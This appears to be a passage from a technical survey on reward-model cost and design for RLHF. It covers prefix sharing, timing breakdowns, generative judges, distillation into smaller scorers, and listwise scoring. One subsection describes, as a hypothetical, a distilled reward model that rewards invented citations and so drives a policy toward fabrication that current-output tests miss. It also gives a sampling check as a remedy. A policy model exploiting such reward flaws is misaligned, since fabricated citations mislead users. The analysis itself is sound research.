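In *Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025), a similar method cut training tokens on grade-school math problems from 82.7 million to 60.6 million. Throughput rose eightfold, far more than a 27% cut in tokens can explain. The run with the method processed 16 outputs at a time, compared with one in the run without it, so most of the gain probably came from using the hardware better. Lu and Luo turned the method off for harder math problems, where outputs were much longer than prompts.

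### Why the same savings apply to reward models

All of these systems speed up policy training, but the same formulas apply to the standard reward model because it is also causal and puts the prompt first. They wouldn't apply to a BERT-style reward model with two-way attention, because its prompt vectors change with each output.

Scoring is also easier to optimize than training. During training, each output's gradient depends on the prompt's keys and values, so PrefixFlow has to sum these gradients over the group before running one backward pass through the prompt. A frozen reward model needs no backward pass, so it only has to keep the prompt's keys and values while it processes the outputs. Li and colleagues note that inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang already reuse shared prompts this way.

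Reward model training can benefit too, since the chosen and rejected outputs share a prompt. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, tested this on DPO, which trains a policy on the same kind of pairs. With only two outputs per prompt, the token count can't fall by more than half. Training throughput rose by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 across six datasets. The speedup was only 1.12 times on a summarization dataset whose prompts were 11 times as long as the outputs, because its sequences were too short to keep the GPUs busy. Packing several examples into one sequence raised the speedup to 1.35 times.

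### How much of a training step goes to scoring

Even a large saving in scoring matters little if scoring is a small part of training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains why a reward model that returns a single number is much faster to run than the policy. The policy generates an output one token at a time, and each token has to wait for the one before it. The reward model receives the finished output and processes all its tokens in parallel in a single forward pass. *SortedRL* (2026) points out that generation also uses GPUs inefficiently, because they have to reload the model's weights from memory at every step.

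Published timings for training with a learned reward model fit this explanation. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of training time. The remaining time, less than a third, covers scoring by the reward model, a frozen reference model and a critic (a model trained to predict future reward), as well as updates to the policy and critic.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a finer breakdown for a 70-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO, which is older than GRPO and uses a critic. In each step, generation takes 30 to 45 seconds, reward scoring takes 5 to 8 seconds, the reference model takes 4 to 6 seconds, and the update takes 8 to 12 seconds. Reward scoring is about 11% of the total at either end of these ranges. These are textbook figures, not measurements from a particular run.

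Two measurements of related methods suggest a similar size:

- *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses a reward model's gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward. This added 5.7% to 9.1% to the total GPU time of GRPO. The gradients need a backward pass, which costs at least about as much as a forward pass, so ordinary scoring probably took no more than that.
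- *RELACE* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on shopping tasks and runs a forward pass over finished attempts to estimate which actions helped. This pass took 6.9 seconds of an 86-second step, or 8%, compared with 49 seconds for generation. It computes likelihoods instead of rewards, but the work is similar.

Rule-based rewards take almost no time to compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used programs to check answers, language and script. Computing the rewards took 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds, over 150 training steps. In the second stage of training, generation took 80.8% of the median step for the 8-billion-parameter model and 86.6% for the 30-billion-parameter one. Runs like these have no reward model to speed up, so they shouldn't count as evidence that a learned reward model is fast.

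Generation also takes a larger share of training when outputs are longer, whatever the reward. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour et al. (2026) found that generation took 49% of the step for a 32-billion-parameter policy, and 58% when they lengthened the outputs to imitate extended reasoning. *SortedRL* reports that generation takes up to 70% of compute for outputs of up to 16,000 tokens.

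If scoring takes 11% of a step, making it free would speed up training by a factor of about 1.12. A bi-encoder would achieve much less, because it still has to encode every output. In the 500-token prompt case, it saves about 1.5% of the scoring compute compared with a joint model that processes the prompt only once, which is less than 0.2% of the training step. That saving is too small to justify the possible loss of accuracy. A smaller joint reward model would save far more.

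### Generative judges

Scoring takes a lot of compute when the scorer has to generate text. If a generative judge writes 500 tokens about each output, it generates 8,000 tokens for a group of 16, and it has to generate the tokens within each verdict one at a time. When each output is 1,000 tokens long, the policy generates 16,000 tokens, so a judge of the same size increases total generation by half. When each output is 500 tokens long, the judge doubles total generation. The judge also has to process the prompt and the output before it starts writing.

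The 500-token figure is an assumption, and real judges' outputs vary in length. In *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), several versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged roughly 270 to 305 tokens per assessment. They compared two outputs at a time and didn't reason at length first. A judge that reasons at length could easily write more than 500 tokens.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the resources a judge uses during training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on science questions, each with a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). The rubrics in their test data averaged 7.5 criteria, and the judge checked each one separately. One run used Qwen3-8B as a generative judge that wrote a verdict on each criterion. The other used a "probe", a small linear layer on the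 last token's hidden state in a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model. The frozen model processes the question, answer and criterion together, so the probe is a joint scorer with the same basic design as the standard reward model.

| | 8B generative judge | 1.7B probe |
|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 24.98 hours | 2.33 hours |
| Elapsed training time | 11 h 12 min | 8 h 52 min |
| Policy's final rubric score | 0.594 | 0.643 |

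The generative judge took 10.7 times as much judging time, but the whole run took only 1.26 times as long because judge calls ran in parallel and both runs spent similar time on generation and updates. Running the calls in parallel allowed 25 hours of judging to fit into an 11-hour run. The GPUs still did the extra work, so elapsed time understates the computation used.

The gap reflects size as well as writing, because the generative judge was 4.7 times larger. If compute grows in proportion to size, the remaining difference is a factor of about 2.3. The judge only had to answer yes or no, so one that writes a long critique would use more compute.

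The probe used less compute than the generative judge and also produced the better policy, which had started at a score of 0.232. But the probe had an advantage because GPT-4o graded the final policies, and the probe had been trained on GPT-4o's labels while the generative judge hadn't. A probe on the 8-billion-parameter model led to a score of only 0.506, so the result doesn't show that probes are always better.

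In some settings, judging takes up much more of a training step. *CogEvol* (2026) trains a model to write web pages for learning, and a language model judge on a server scores the pages. The training loop waits until the server has scored the whole batch. In tests that imitated the training workload, scoring took about 55 seconds per step with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 81 seconds with a 27-billion-parameter one. The budget for a step was 120 seconds, so scoring would take up 46% to 68% of it.

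Extra judge calls also lengthen training. In *RRC* (2026), training with a generative reward model took 10.5 hours. A version that ran additional comparisons to rank the outputs took 13.2 hours, but it raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, from 35.8% to 38.7%.

Developers can reduce this time and computation without encoding the texts separately. Lu and Luo compute each reward as soon as its output is finished, while the policy is still generating others, so scoring delays the next step less. With a rubric, the judge can also process the prompt and output once and reuse the result for every criterion, as long as the criterion comes last. *Prefix Grouper* suggests this for judges that ask several short questions about one long answer. With a 500-token prompt, a 1,000-token output and eight criteria of 50 tokens each, the judge would process 1,900 tokens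 instead of 12,400. It would still have to write each verdict. Developers can avoid this with a scorer that returns a number directly, and the probe shows that such a scorer can still process the texts together.

### Where separate encoding would pay off

A bi-encoder saves a lot of computation when the same outputs have to be scored against many prompts. Suppose a company wants to score 10,000 approved support replies of 500 tokens each against 10,000 customer questions of 100 tokens each. A bi-encoder encodes each text once, or 6 million tokens in all. A joint model has to process 100 million pairs. Even if it puts the reply first and processes each reply only once, it still has to process the 100 question tokens in every pair, which comes to about 10 billion tokens, roughly 1,700 times as many as the bi-encoder.

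RLHF rarely requires scoring every prompt against every output. Each output answers one prompt, so 10,000 outputs make 10,000 pairs to score, not 100 million. When training reuses old outputs, developers can reuse their stored scores too, as long as the reward model hasn't changed.

The other suitable setting is search over stored responses, where a system picks an existing answer instead of generating a new one, as the poly-encoder does with dialogue replies. With a million stored responses, a bi-encoder could find the best 100 for a new prompt, and a standard reward model could then score each of those together with the prompt. This is the usual search pipeline with a reward model as the reranker. The bi-encoder saves as much computation here as in search because the responses can be encoded before the prompt arrives.

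## Distilling an expensive scorer into a cheap one

Small reward models save computation but tend to be less accurate when trained on ordinary labels. Distillation is the standard way to limit this loss of accuracy. A large, accurate scorer (the teacher) scores many examples, and a model that needs less compute (the student) learns to reproduce those scores. In search, the student is either a bi-encoder, which can search a whole collection, or a smaller cross-encoder, which reranks faster.

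### Copying the teacher's margin

The earliest distillation of a cross-encoder into a bi-encoder known to Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, comes from Hofstätter, Althammer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Efficient Neural Ranking Models with Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation*. They first train a cross-encoder teacher on the collection's labels with RankNet, a pairwise loss that has the same formula as the Bradley-Terry loss. The teacher then scores training triples, each made up of a query q, a passage d⁺ labeled relevant and a passage d⁻ without that label. The student learns from these scores through a loss called Margin-MSE (margin mean squared error):

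L = ((s(q, d⁺) − s(q, d⁻)) − (t(q, d⁺) − t(q, d⁻)))²

Here s is the student's score and t is the teacher's. Suppose the query is about dental hygienists' pay in Nebraska. The teacher gives 9.0 to a page with hourly rates in Omaha and 6.5 to a page about hygienists' pay in Iowa, so its margin is 2.5. If the student's scores are 4.0 and 3.0, its margin is 1.0 and the loss is (1.0 − 2.5)² = 2.25. Student scores of 20.0 and 17.5 would make the loss zero, because the loss depends only on the two margins.

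A win/lose label for this triple would show only that the Omaha page wins. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the student's margin grows, so it would push a margin of 2.5 past 5, but Margin-MSE would push a margin of 5 back down to the teacher's 2.5. If the losing page were about car insurance, the label would stay the same, but the teacher's margin might be 12.

The teacher's margin can also be negative. Many relevant passages in MS MARCO have no label, so d⁻ may answer the query better than d⁺. If the teacher scores d⁻ one point higher, the student learns to rank the two passages in the opposite order from their labels. Hofstätter and colleagues left the labels out of the loss because the teacher's order agreed with them in more than 98% of training pairs.

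Enough labels on the same pair can show how strong a preference is. If 92 of 100 annotators preferred one output, Bradley-Terry training would give a margin of about 2.4, since σ(2.4) ≈ 0.92. But developers often have only one label per pair. A teacher has learned from many pairs, so its margin can be used to estimate how 100 annotators would have split.

The margins matter for GRPO because its advantages depend on how the scores in a group are spaced. In the earlier example, scores of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 gave the third output an advantage of 0 and the fourth 1.60. If a student kept that order but spaced its scores evenly, the advantages would be 0.45 and 1.34, so it would train the policy differently even though it ranked every pair the same way as the teacher.

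Dropping the original labels may not suit every student. *An Empirical Study of Uniform-Architecture Knowledge Distillation in Document Ranking* (Qin, Liu and Zheng, 2023) found that a pairwise loss on those labels was critical when the student was a small cross-encoder. Making the student also imitate the teacher's intermediate layers could hurt its performance.

### How close search students get to their teachers

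A DistilBERT bi-encoder trained with Margin-MSE on the scores of three cross-encoders reached an MRR@10 of 0.323 on MS MARCO. Lin and colleagues conclude that distilling from cross-encoders works better than training bi-encoders directly. But the smallest cross-encoder Rosa and colleagues tested, about the same size as DistilBERT, scored 0.356, so distillation probably left a sizable gap between the two kinds of model.

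In *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test with cross-encoders as both teacher and student. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5 at each of four sizes, using the same MS MARCO queries and passages. They trained one version on labels with a contrastive loss, which raises the score of the relevant passage relative to several irrelevant ones. They trained the other to match how the 7B label-trained model distributed its scores over the same passages. The table shows MRR@10 on MS MARCO and average nDCG@10 on 13 BEIR datasets, both multiplied by 100.

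| Size | MS MARCO, labels | MS MARCO, distilled | BEIR, labels | BEIR, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 42.1 | 43.5 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| 1.5B | 43.5 | 43.9 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
| 3B | 43.9 | 44.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| 7B | 44.8 (teacher) | 44.7 | 56.5 (teacher) | 55.8 |

On MS MARCO, distillation closed about half of the 0.5B model's gap to the teacher and nearly all of the 3B model's. On BEIR, it didn't help the 0.5B model, but the 3B student scored higher than its teacher. Xu and colleagues attribute the 3B result to Quora, the duplicate-question dataset, and report that without it the teacher leads by 56.2 to 55.5. But the teacher's scores on the other 12 datasets in their table average 54.6, not 56.2, so the student seems to be ahead even without Quora.

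Distillation stopped helping when the student was as large as the teacher. The 7B student was no better than its teacher on MS MARCO and 0.7 points worse on BEIR. Distillation also helped less when the labeled data was broader. With a training set drawn from seven datasets, it raised the average benchmark score by 0.5 points for the 0.5B model and 0.2 for the 3B model. As Xu and colleagues added more of this data, label-trained models eventually overtook distilled ones on the datasets in the training mix, but the distilled models stayed ahead on seven other datasets.

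A plausible explanation is that a student also learns its teacher's mistakes, which a large set of labels can correct. In unfamiliar domains, the labels are less directly useful, and the teacher's graded scores seem to generalize better. That would favor distillation for reward models, because a policy's outputs also become unfamiliar to the reward model as the policy trains.

Hugging Face's 2026 *Introducing the Ettin Reranker Family* shows how small a student can be. It describes six cross-encoders trained to match the scores of a 1.54-billion-parameter reranker. The loss is the squared difference between the student's score and the teacher's, so the student has to copy the teacher's absolute scores as well as the margins between them. The table shows five of the six, with average nDCG@10 on ten English retrieval tasks after reranking the top 100 results from six embedding models. Speed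 is in query-document pairs per second on one H100 GPU.

| Reranker | nDCG@10 | Share of the teacher's gain | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4934 | – | – |
| 17M student | 0.5576 | 54% | 7,517 |
| 32M student | 0.5779 | 72% | 6,602 |
| 68M student | 0.5915 | 83% | 4,913 |
| 150M student | 0.5994 | 90% | 3,237 |
| 1B student | 0.6114 | 100% | 928 |
| 1.54B teacher | 0.6115 | 100% | 387 |

The 150M student has a tenth of the teacher's parameters, keeps 90% of the improvement and runs eight times faster, partly because more efficient software skips padding. These models have no label-trained version for comparison, so the table shows how close the students get to the teacher but not how much of that is due to distillation. The teacher also limits what this recipe can achieve. Hugging Face expects that matching the 0.6367 scored by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reranker would require a stronger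 teacher.

### From a judge to a reward model

For reward models, the teacher is often a generative judge. Usually the judge only marks the better of two outputs, and the student learns from that label with the Bradley-Terry loss. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) also uses numerical quality scores from the judge and trains the student with what amounts to Margin-MSE.

They add two other changes. The judge rewrites each rejected output with as few edits as possible, so that the two outputs in a pair differ mainly in quality, not in length or style. The student also continues to be trained to generate text, using the judge's answers, which is meant to preserve its knowledge of language. The student is a 3B Qwen2.5 model trained on 10,000 instructions. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench as the changes accumulate.

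| Training | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| + margins | 72.7 | 75.7 |
| + minimal edits | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| + text generation | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| The teacher itself | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The full method closes about three-quarters of the gap between the label-trained student and GPT-4o. Margins account for 2.4 of the 9.2 points gained, so most of the gain comes from the other two changes. With only 1,000 instructions, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels fell to 50.3%, roughly chance, while the full method reached 76.1%. Each example evidently provides much more information when it includes more than a verdict.

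The students are weaker on harder tests. On the hard part of RM-Bench, another reward model benchmark, GPT-4o scored 48.2%, the fully distilled student 32.2% and the label-trained student 13.6%. The label-trained student scored so far below chance that it must have been systematically choosing the wrong output, presumably because of some superficial feature.

Zhou and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B policies against students distilled from GPT-4o. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 8.9% before reinforcement learning. GRPO raised it to 17.9% with the label-trained student and 20.1% with the fully distilled one. Results were similar for two other algorithms and a second set of prompts. GPT-4o was both the teacher and the evaluator, which may inflate the overall improvement, though both students had learned from it. They didn't train a policy on GPT-4o's own scores,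 so the experiment doesn't show how much performance is lost through distillation.

A student can also save computation when it is as large as its teacher. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the recommendation system of the shopping site Taobao, which predicts what kinds of product a user may want and writes a short explanation for each recommendation. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B judge checks each output on several criteria, then combines the results into one of three grades. Its decisions on whether an output deserves the top grade match those of human annotators in 82% of cases for predictions and 70% for explanations.

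The Taobao team turns the trained judge into a reward model by replacing its text output with a single number. The student is therefore presumably as large as the judge, and it saves computation by not writing out several assessments. Its training loss compares each output with all lower-graded ones. People rated 40.7% of explanations as high quality when the policy was trained with this reward model, compared with 37.6% when the reward model learned from each grade separately. Both reward models are distilled students, so this comparison supports training on relative quality but doesn't show how the student compares with the full judge.

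The teacher can be ordinary code. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs, each scoring answers on a criterion such as logical coherence. They kept fewer than 20 programs per dataset, choosing those that did best on 500 labeled examples, and combined their votes. These committees averaged 78.1% accuracy on five preference datasets, about the same as a 13B language model judge, and ran 47 times faster. GPT-5 with thinking scored 85.7%.

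Huang and colleagues then trained two 3B reward models on each of two datasets, one on the programs' labels and the other on GPT-4's. The programs' labels cost about $7 per dataset, compared with $364 and $296 for GPT-4's. On test data from the same datasets, the reward models trained on GPT-4's labels scored 5 and 7 points higher. On RewardBench, the models trained on the programs' labels scored 55.8% and 61.6%, compared with 52.2% and 57.5% for those trained on GPT-4's. All four RewardBench scores are weak, and they did not report training a policy with any of the models, so the clearest advantage of the programs is their low labeling cost.

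Some reward models are as small as the Ettin students. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) trained BERT-style encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters on preference data, without a teacher. Separate 400M models for chat, reasoning and safety averaged 86.4% on RewardBench, compared with 91.0% for a 70B reward model. They matched the larger model on reasoning (91.2% against 90.6%) but were far behind on chat (78.8% against 89.7%). The comparison favors the small models because they read both outputs at once, while in the standard test the reward model scores each output separately. Pan did not use them to train a policy.

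Small reward models seem to work best as specialists. A single 400M model trained on all three areas scored 75.6%, while three 150M specialists averaged 78.4%. A 3B student that Zhou and colleagues distilled on Arabic data scored 85.4% on Arabic preferences, compared with 83.2% for the best of five general 8B reward models. A team training a policy for one narrow task may therefore need a much smaller reward model than a team training a general assistant.

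### The policy as the student

In the form of distillation that Jin and colleagues describe, the reward model is the teacher and the policy is the student. Their argument rests on a known result about maximizing a reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. For the best possible policy π,

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and c(x) depends only on the prompt. The first term, which they call γ, works as the policy's own score for an output. If β is 0.1 and training makes an output ten times more likely, its γ is 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23. Since c(x) cancels when two outputs share a prompt, a search loss can train the policy with γ in place of the retriever's score.

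Their method, LARPO, does this repeatedly. The policy generates ten outputs per prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on outputs from the top and bottom of the ranking. LARPO has three versions, each with a different loss from search research. If the reward model ranks three outputs A, B and C in that order, but the policy's γ values for them are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, the policy wrongly favors B.

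| Loss | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (DPO) | A with C | 0.55 |
| Contrastive | A with B and C together | 1.13 |
| ListMLE | A with B and C together, then B with C | 1.57 |
| LambdaRank | A with B, A with C, and B with C | 1.85 |

The pairwise loss for A and C ignores the mistake about B, while the other three include it. (LambdaRank in search also weights each pair by its effect on nDCG, but LARPO's version treats all pairs equally.)

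None of these losses uses the size of the reward gaps. Reward scores of 3.0, 2.9 and −4.0 would give the same values as 3.0, −3.9 and −4.0. LARPO is therefore distillation in a looser sense than Margin-MSE, whose counterpart for a policy would be

L = ((γ_A − γ_B) − (r_A − r_B))²

By the equation above, a policy that brought this loss to zero on every pair would be optimal for the penalized reward.

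Jin and colleagues report average relative improvements of 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 13.7% on the hard version of MixEval, another test set. The AlpacaEval figure matches LARPO's average gain over SimPO, the strongest baseline, across four comparisons in which LARPO uses LambdaRank. SimPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. The gains vary widely. The length-corrected win rate rises from 21.5% to 34.9% when training starts from a base Mistral model, but only from 32.1% to 32.9% when it starts from the instruction-tuned version.

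LARPO also differs from its baselines in more than the loss. It generates ten outputs per prompt, while the iterative DPO baseline generates two, so LARPO can choose from more outputs and train on clearer contrasts. A separate experiment isolates the loss by training policies for three rounds with each loss. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
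|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| Pairwise | 41.4 | 36.4 |
| Contrastive | 43.4 | 38.4 |
| ListMLE | 49.8 | 38.0 |
| LambdaRank | 43.8 | 40.3 |

For Mistral, the ordinary pairwise loss gains 15.3 points and the best search loss adds 3.9, for a total of 19.2. For Gemma, the pairwise loss gains 5.0 points and the best search loss adds 8.4, but the best search loss is not the same one as for Mistral. Search research was therefore a source of useful losses, but it didn't establish which one to use. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier method, LiPO, had already applied ranking losses to preference training.

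The choice of reward model often mattered more than the loss. When Jin and colleagues replaced the original reward model with a stronger one, LARPO's win rates rose by 5 to 10 points in five of six comparisons. This supports the distillation view, since a student model should improve when its teacher does.

In another experiment, Mistral 7B solved 76.8% of grade-school math problems with its single most likely answer after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. For 97.4% of the problems, at least one of 100 sampled answers was right. DPO raised these figures to 79.9% and 98.3%. The single answer improved more, as we would expect if the policy had learned some of the ranking that a reward model would otherwise do in best-of-n.

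The search analogy is weaker for what the student learns from the teacher. A reranker and a retriever both judge relevance, so the student learns to do the same job more accurately. But a reward model can introduce preferences about style or safety that the policy's earlier training lacked, as Jin and colleagues point out. The policy may then learn a new goal, and matching the teacher more closely does not by itself mean its answers are better.

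### When outputs drift away from the teacher's labels

In search, a student model scores roughly the same kind of text that its teacher scored. Xu and colleagues, for example, took their training passages from the top 200 results of the retriever whose output the students would later rerank. A student reward model also starts out scoring text similar to what its teacher scored, but the policy's outputs then change in response to the student's scores.

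Even a small difference between teacher and student can become important this way. Suppose a student gives the same scores as its teacher, except that it adds one point to any output with an invented citation. If 2% of the labeled outputs have one, the bonus affects only the 3.9% of pairs in which exactly one output does, so the student agrees with the teacher on at least 96% of pairs. But the bonus rewards the policy for inventing citations, and once half of its outputs contain one, the bonus affects half of all pairs. If every output ends up with an invented citation, the bonus cancels out, and a test on current outputs would miss the problem because the student would again agree with the teacher on every pair.

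This doesn't always happen within a single training run. The 1.7B probe in the rubric experiment by Xie and colleagues was such a student, and training against it still greatly improved the policy, as graded by the probe's teacher.

A direct remedy is to have the teacher label fresh outputs during training. The Taobao team describes a cycle in which the judge grades the current policy's outputs, the reward model learns from the new grades, and the policy trains on the updated rewards. They expect this to keep improving quality without new human labels. But they published a comparison of two reward model losses, not of an updated reward model and a frozen one, so the benefit of relabeling remains unclear. The results for the image reward model HPSv3++ don't settle the question either, because the newer comparisons weren't the only change from its predecessor.

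LARPO and iterative DPO also label fresh outputs, but they update only the policy, so any flaw in the reward model remains. Iterative DPO had mixed results compared with DPO on fixed pairs. When training started from the base Mistral model, iterative DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 18.9%, compared with 15.1% for fixed pairs. When training started from the instruction-tuned model, the rates were 20.4% and 26.8%. The fixed-pair results come from another group's models, so differences in setup may explain part of these gaps.

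*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses fresh text for a different purpose. It trains a generative judge, the student, on critiques the judge itself writes about fixed pairs of outputs. Teachers specialized in math, code and safety evaluate each token of those critiques, and training makes a token more likely when the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. Averaged over eight benchmarks, this improved on ordinary reinforcement learning across all three areas by a relative 4.6% to 5.6%. The method doesn't address changes in the policy's outputs.

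Developers could check for drift by having the teacher score a sample of the outputs. If the teacher uses ten times as much compute per output as the student, having the student score every output and the teacher score 5% of them takes 15% of the compute the teacher would need to score them all. The sample should pair some current outputs with older ones for the same prompts. In the citation example, an older output without the citation would expose the student's error, even after every current output had one.

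## Scoring several candidates together

The standard reward model processes the prompt together with one output at a time. Developers can have it process several outputs together without changing how the prompt and each output interact. Comparing outputs could make some mistakes easier to find. If one output gives 408 for 17 × 24 and another gives 407, a scorer with access to both can detect the disagreement and check that step.

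### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise scoring

*How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) sorts rerankers into three types. A pointwise reranker scores each candidate by itself, a pairwise one picks the better of two, and a listwise one orders many candidates given in a single input. The table shows how many calls each type needs for K candidates. The last column gives the token count for a 500-token prompt and 16 outputs of 1,000 tokens each, assuming no call reuses computation from another.

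| Method | Calls | Calls, K = 16 | Tokens, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | K | 16 | 24,000 |
| Pairwise, every pair once | K(K − 1)/2 | 120 | 300,000 |
| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | K(K − 1) | 240 | 600,000 |
| Pairwise, knockout tournament | K − 1 | 15 | 37,500 |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 16,500 |

The generative judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) accepts exactly two outputs and reasons in writing before it picks one. For best-of-n, it runs a knockout tournament, which takes four rounds for 16 outputs. A knockout only finds a winner, so for reinforcement learning the judge compares every pair, or a sample of the pairs, and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which serve as rewards.

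*Rank-K* (2025) notes that pairwise verdicts may not be transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The winner of a knockout tournament then depends on the order in which the candidates are paired.

Listwise scoring needs only one call if all the candidates fit into the model's context window. *RankLLM* (2025) calls fitting them in a common challenge. When they don't fit, listwise rerankers usually move a sliding window through the list and rank the candidates inside it, as *FIRST* (2024) describes. With 100 candidates, a sliding window of 20 that moves ten places at a time needs nine calls. These have to run one after another, because each window includes the best candidates from the one before.

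*JointRank* (2025) instead uses overlapping blocks, which can run in parallel. If 20 blocks of ten candidates include each of the 100 candidates twice, a candidate shares a block with at most 18 of the other 99. A GRPO group of 16 often fits into one call, but 16 math solutions of 12,000 tokens each would take 192,000 tokens.

### When comparing documents helps a reranker

Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) found in *Set-Encoder* that rerankers often gain nothing from comparing passages. Their model puts each passage in its own input sequence with the query, as a pointwise cross-encoder does, but adds an "interaction token" to every sequence. Tokens in one sequence can attend to the interaction tokens of all the others, so some information about each passage reaches the rest. Position numbers start from zero in every sequence, so the order of the passages can't affect their scores.

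The table shows nDCG@10 for reranking BM25's top 100 passages in two years of the TREC Deep Learning competition.

| Reranker | Passages per input | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoELECTRA, 330M | 1 | 0.733 | 0.727 |
| Set-Encoder, 330M | 100, linked by interaction tokens | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| RankZephyr, 7B | up to 20 | 0.719 | 0.720 |
| GPT-4o | up to 20 | 0.725 | 0.719 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.732 | 0.711 |

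The pointwise model, monoELECTRA, does about as well as the others, and none of the differences from the Set-Encoder is statistically significant. After ordinary training, the Set-Encoder didn't use its interaction tokens, so Schlatt and colleagues had to add a duplicate-detection task to train it to use them.

The Set-Encoder paper points out that human judges grade each passage independently in these tests, and that nDCG doesn't penalize repetition. On a modified task where near-duplicates of higher-ranked passages counted as worthless, the Set-Encoder beat the pointwise model. The pointwise model had also learned from rankings produced by RankZephyr, a listwise model, so it may have benefited indirectly from comparisons between passages.

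Newer evidence is more favorable to listwise reranking. *Re³Rank* (2026) reports that its listwise rerankers beat pointwise Qwen3 rerankers of the same size by 8.0 to 8.8 points of nDCG@10 when both reordered the same 50 candidates. But the listwise models also wrote up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before ranking, so we can't attribute all of the gain to comparing documents.

### Listwise training for a pointwise scorer

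A reranker can learn from comparisons and still score one document at a time. In *ERANK*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reason about a single document and then give it an integer score from 0 to 10. They first fine-tuned it on reasoning and scores from a larger model, then trained it further with GRPO. In that second stage, the model scored each of a query's 20 documents five times, and the training program sorted all 100 scores into one ranking.

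The reward for each score depended on its place in that ranking. For a relevant document, the reward was 1 divided by the score's rank, so first place received 1 and fourth place 0.25. A score for an irrelevant document was penalized if it ranked above any score for a relevant one. If it ranked below them all, its reward was higher the closer it was to the fine-tuned model's original score.

This listwise reward raised the average score across four groups of benchmarks from 32.8 to 33.8. A pointwise reward for matching the larger model's scores lowered it to 31.1.

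On BRIGHT, the reasoning-heavy benchmark, ERank reranked BM25's candidates with an nDCG@10 of 22.7 at 4 billion parameters and 24.4 at 32 billion. Rearank, the better of two listwise rerankers with 7 billion parameters, scored 17.4. Rearank scored higher than every ERank model on BEIR and TREC Deep Learning, but the 4B ERank model was about six times faster than the listwise rerankers.

Cai and colleagues also report much higher BRIGHT scores of 38.7 for the 4B model and 40.2 for the 32B model. In that test, a stronger retriever supplied the candidates, using queries that GPT-4 had expanded, and the final ranking combined ERank's scores with BM25's. Without BM25's scores, the 4B model scored 30.5, the same as the retriever alone. A 32B listwise reranker scored 40.0 with the same kind of combination, about the same as the 32B ERank model.

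The standard reward model learns from pairs of outputs and scores outputs one at a time. ERank suggests that training it on larger groups might improve it without slowing down scoring.

### One pass for several outputs

Scoring outputs together may help reward models more than rerankers, because preference labels come from comparisons, while search judges usually grade each passage separately. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a reward model for questions about images and videos that scores N outputs in one forward pass. Its input is

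[prompt, output 1, separator, output 2, separator, ..., output N]

The separator is a special token that marks the boundary between two outputs. The model takes the hidden state at each output's last token and passes it through a value head, a small two-layer network that turns it into a score. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss

L = −log(e^(r_best) / Σ_i e^(r_i))

where r_best is the score of the output that annotators ranked first. If the best of four outputs scores 2 and the others score 1, 0 and 0, the fraction is 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. With two outputs, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

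The layout resembles Prefix Grouper's, but this model allows attention between outputs, which Prefix Grouper blocks. Attention is causal, so each output's tokens can attend to earlier outputs but not later ones.

Yang and colleagues compared this design with a standard reward model that scores each output separately. They used two base models with 4 billion parameters each. The table shows accuracy in percent. The reward model has to pick the better of two outputs in the first four benchmarks and the best of four in the last two.

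| Benchmark | Molmo2, joint | Molmo2, single | Qwen3-VL, joint | Qwen3-VL, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| VideoRewardBench | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
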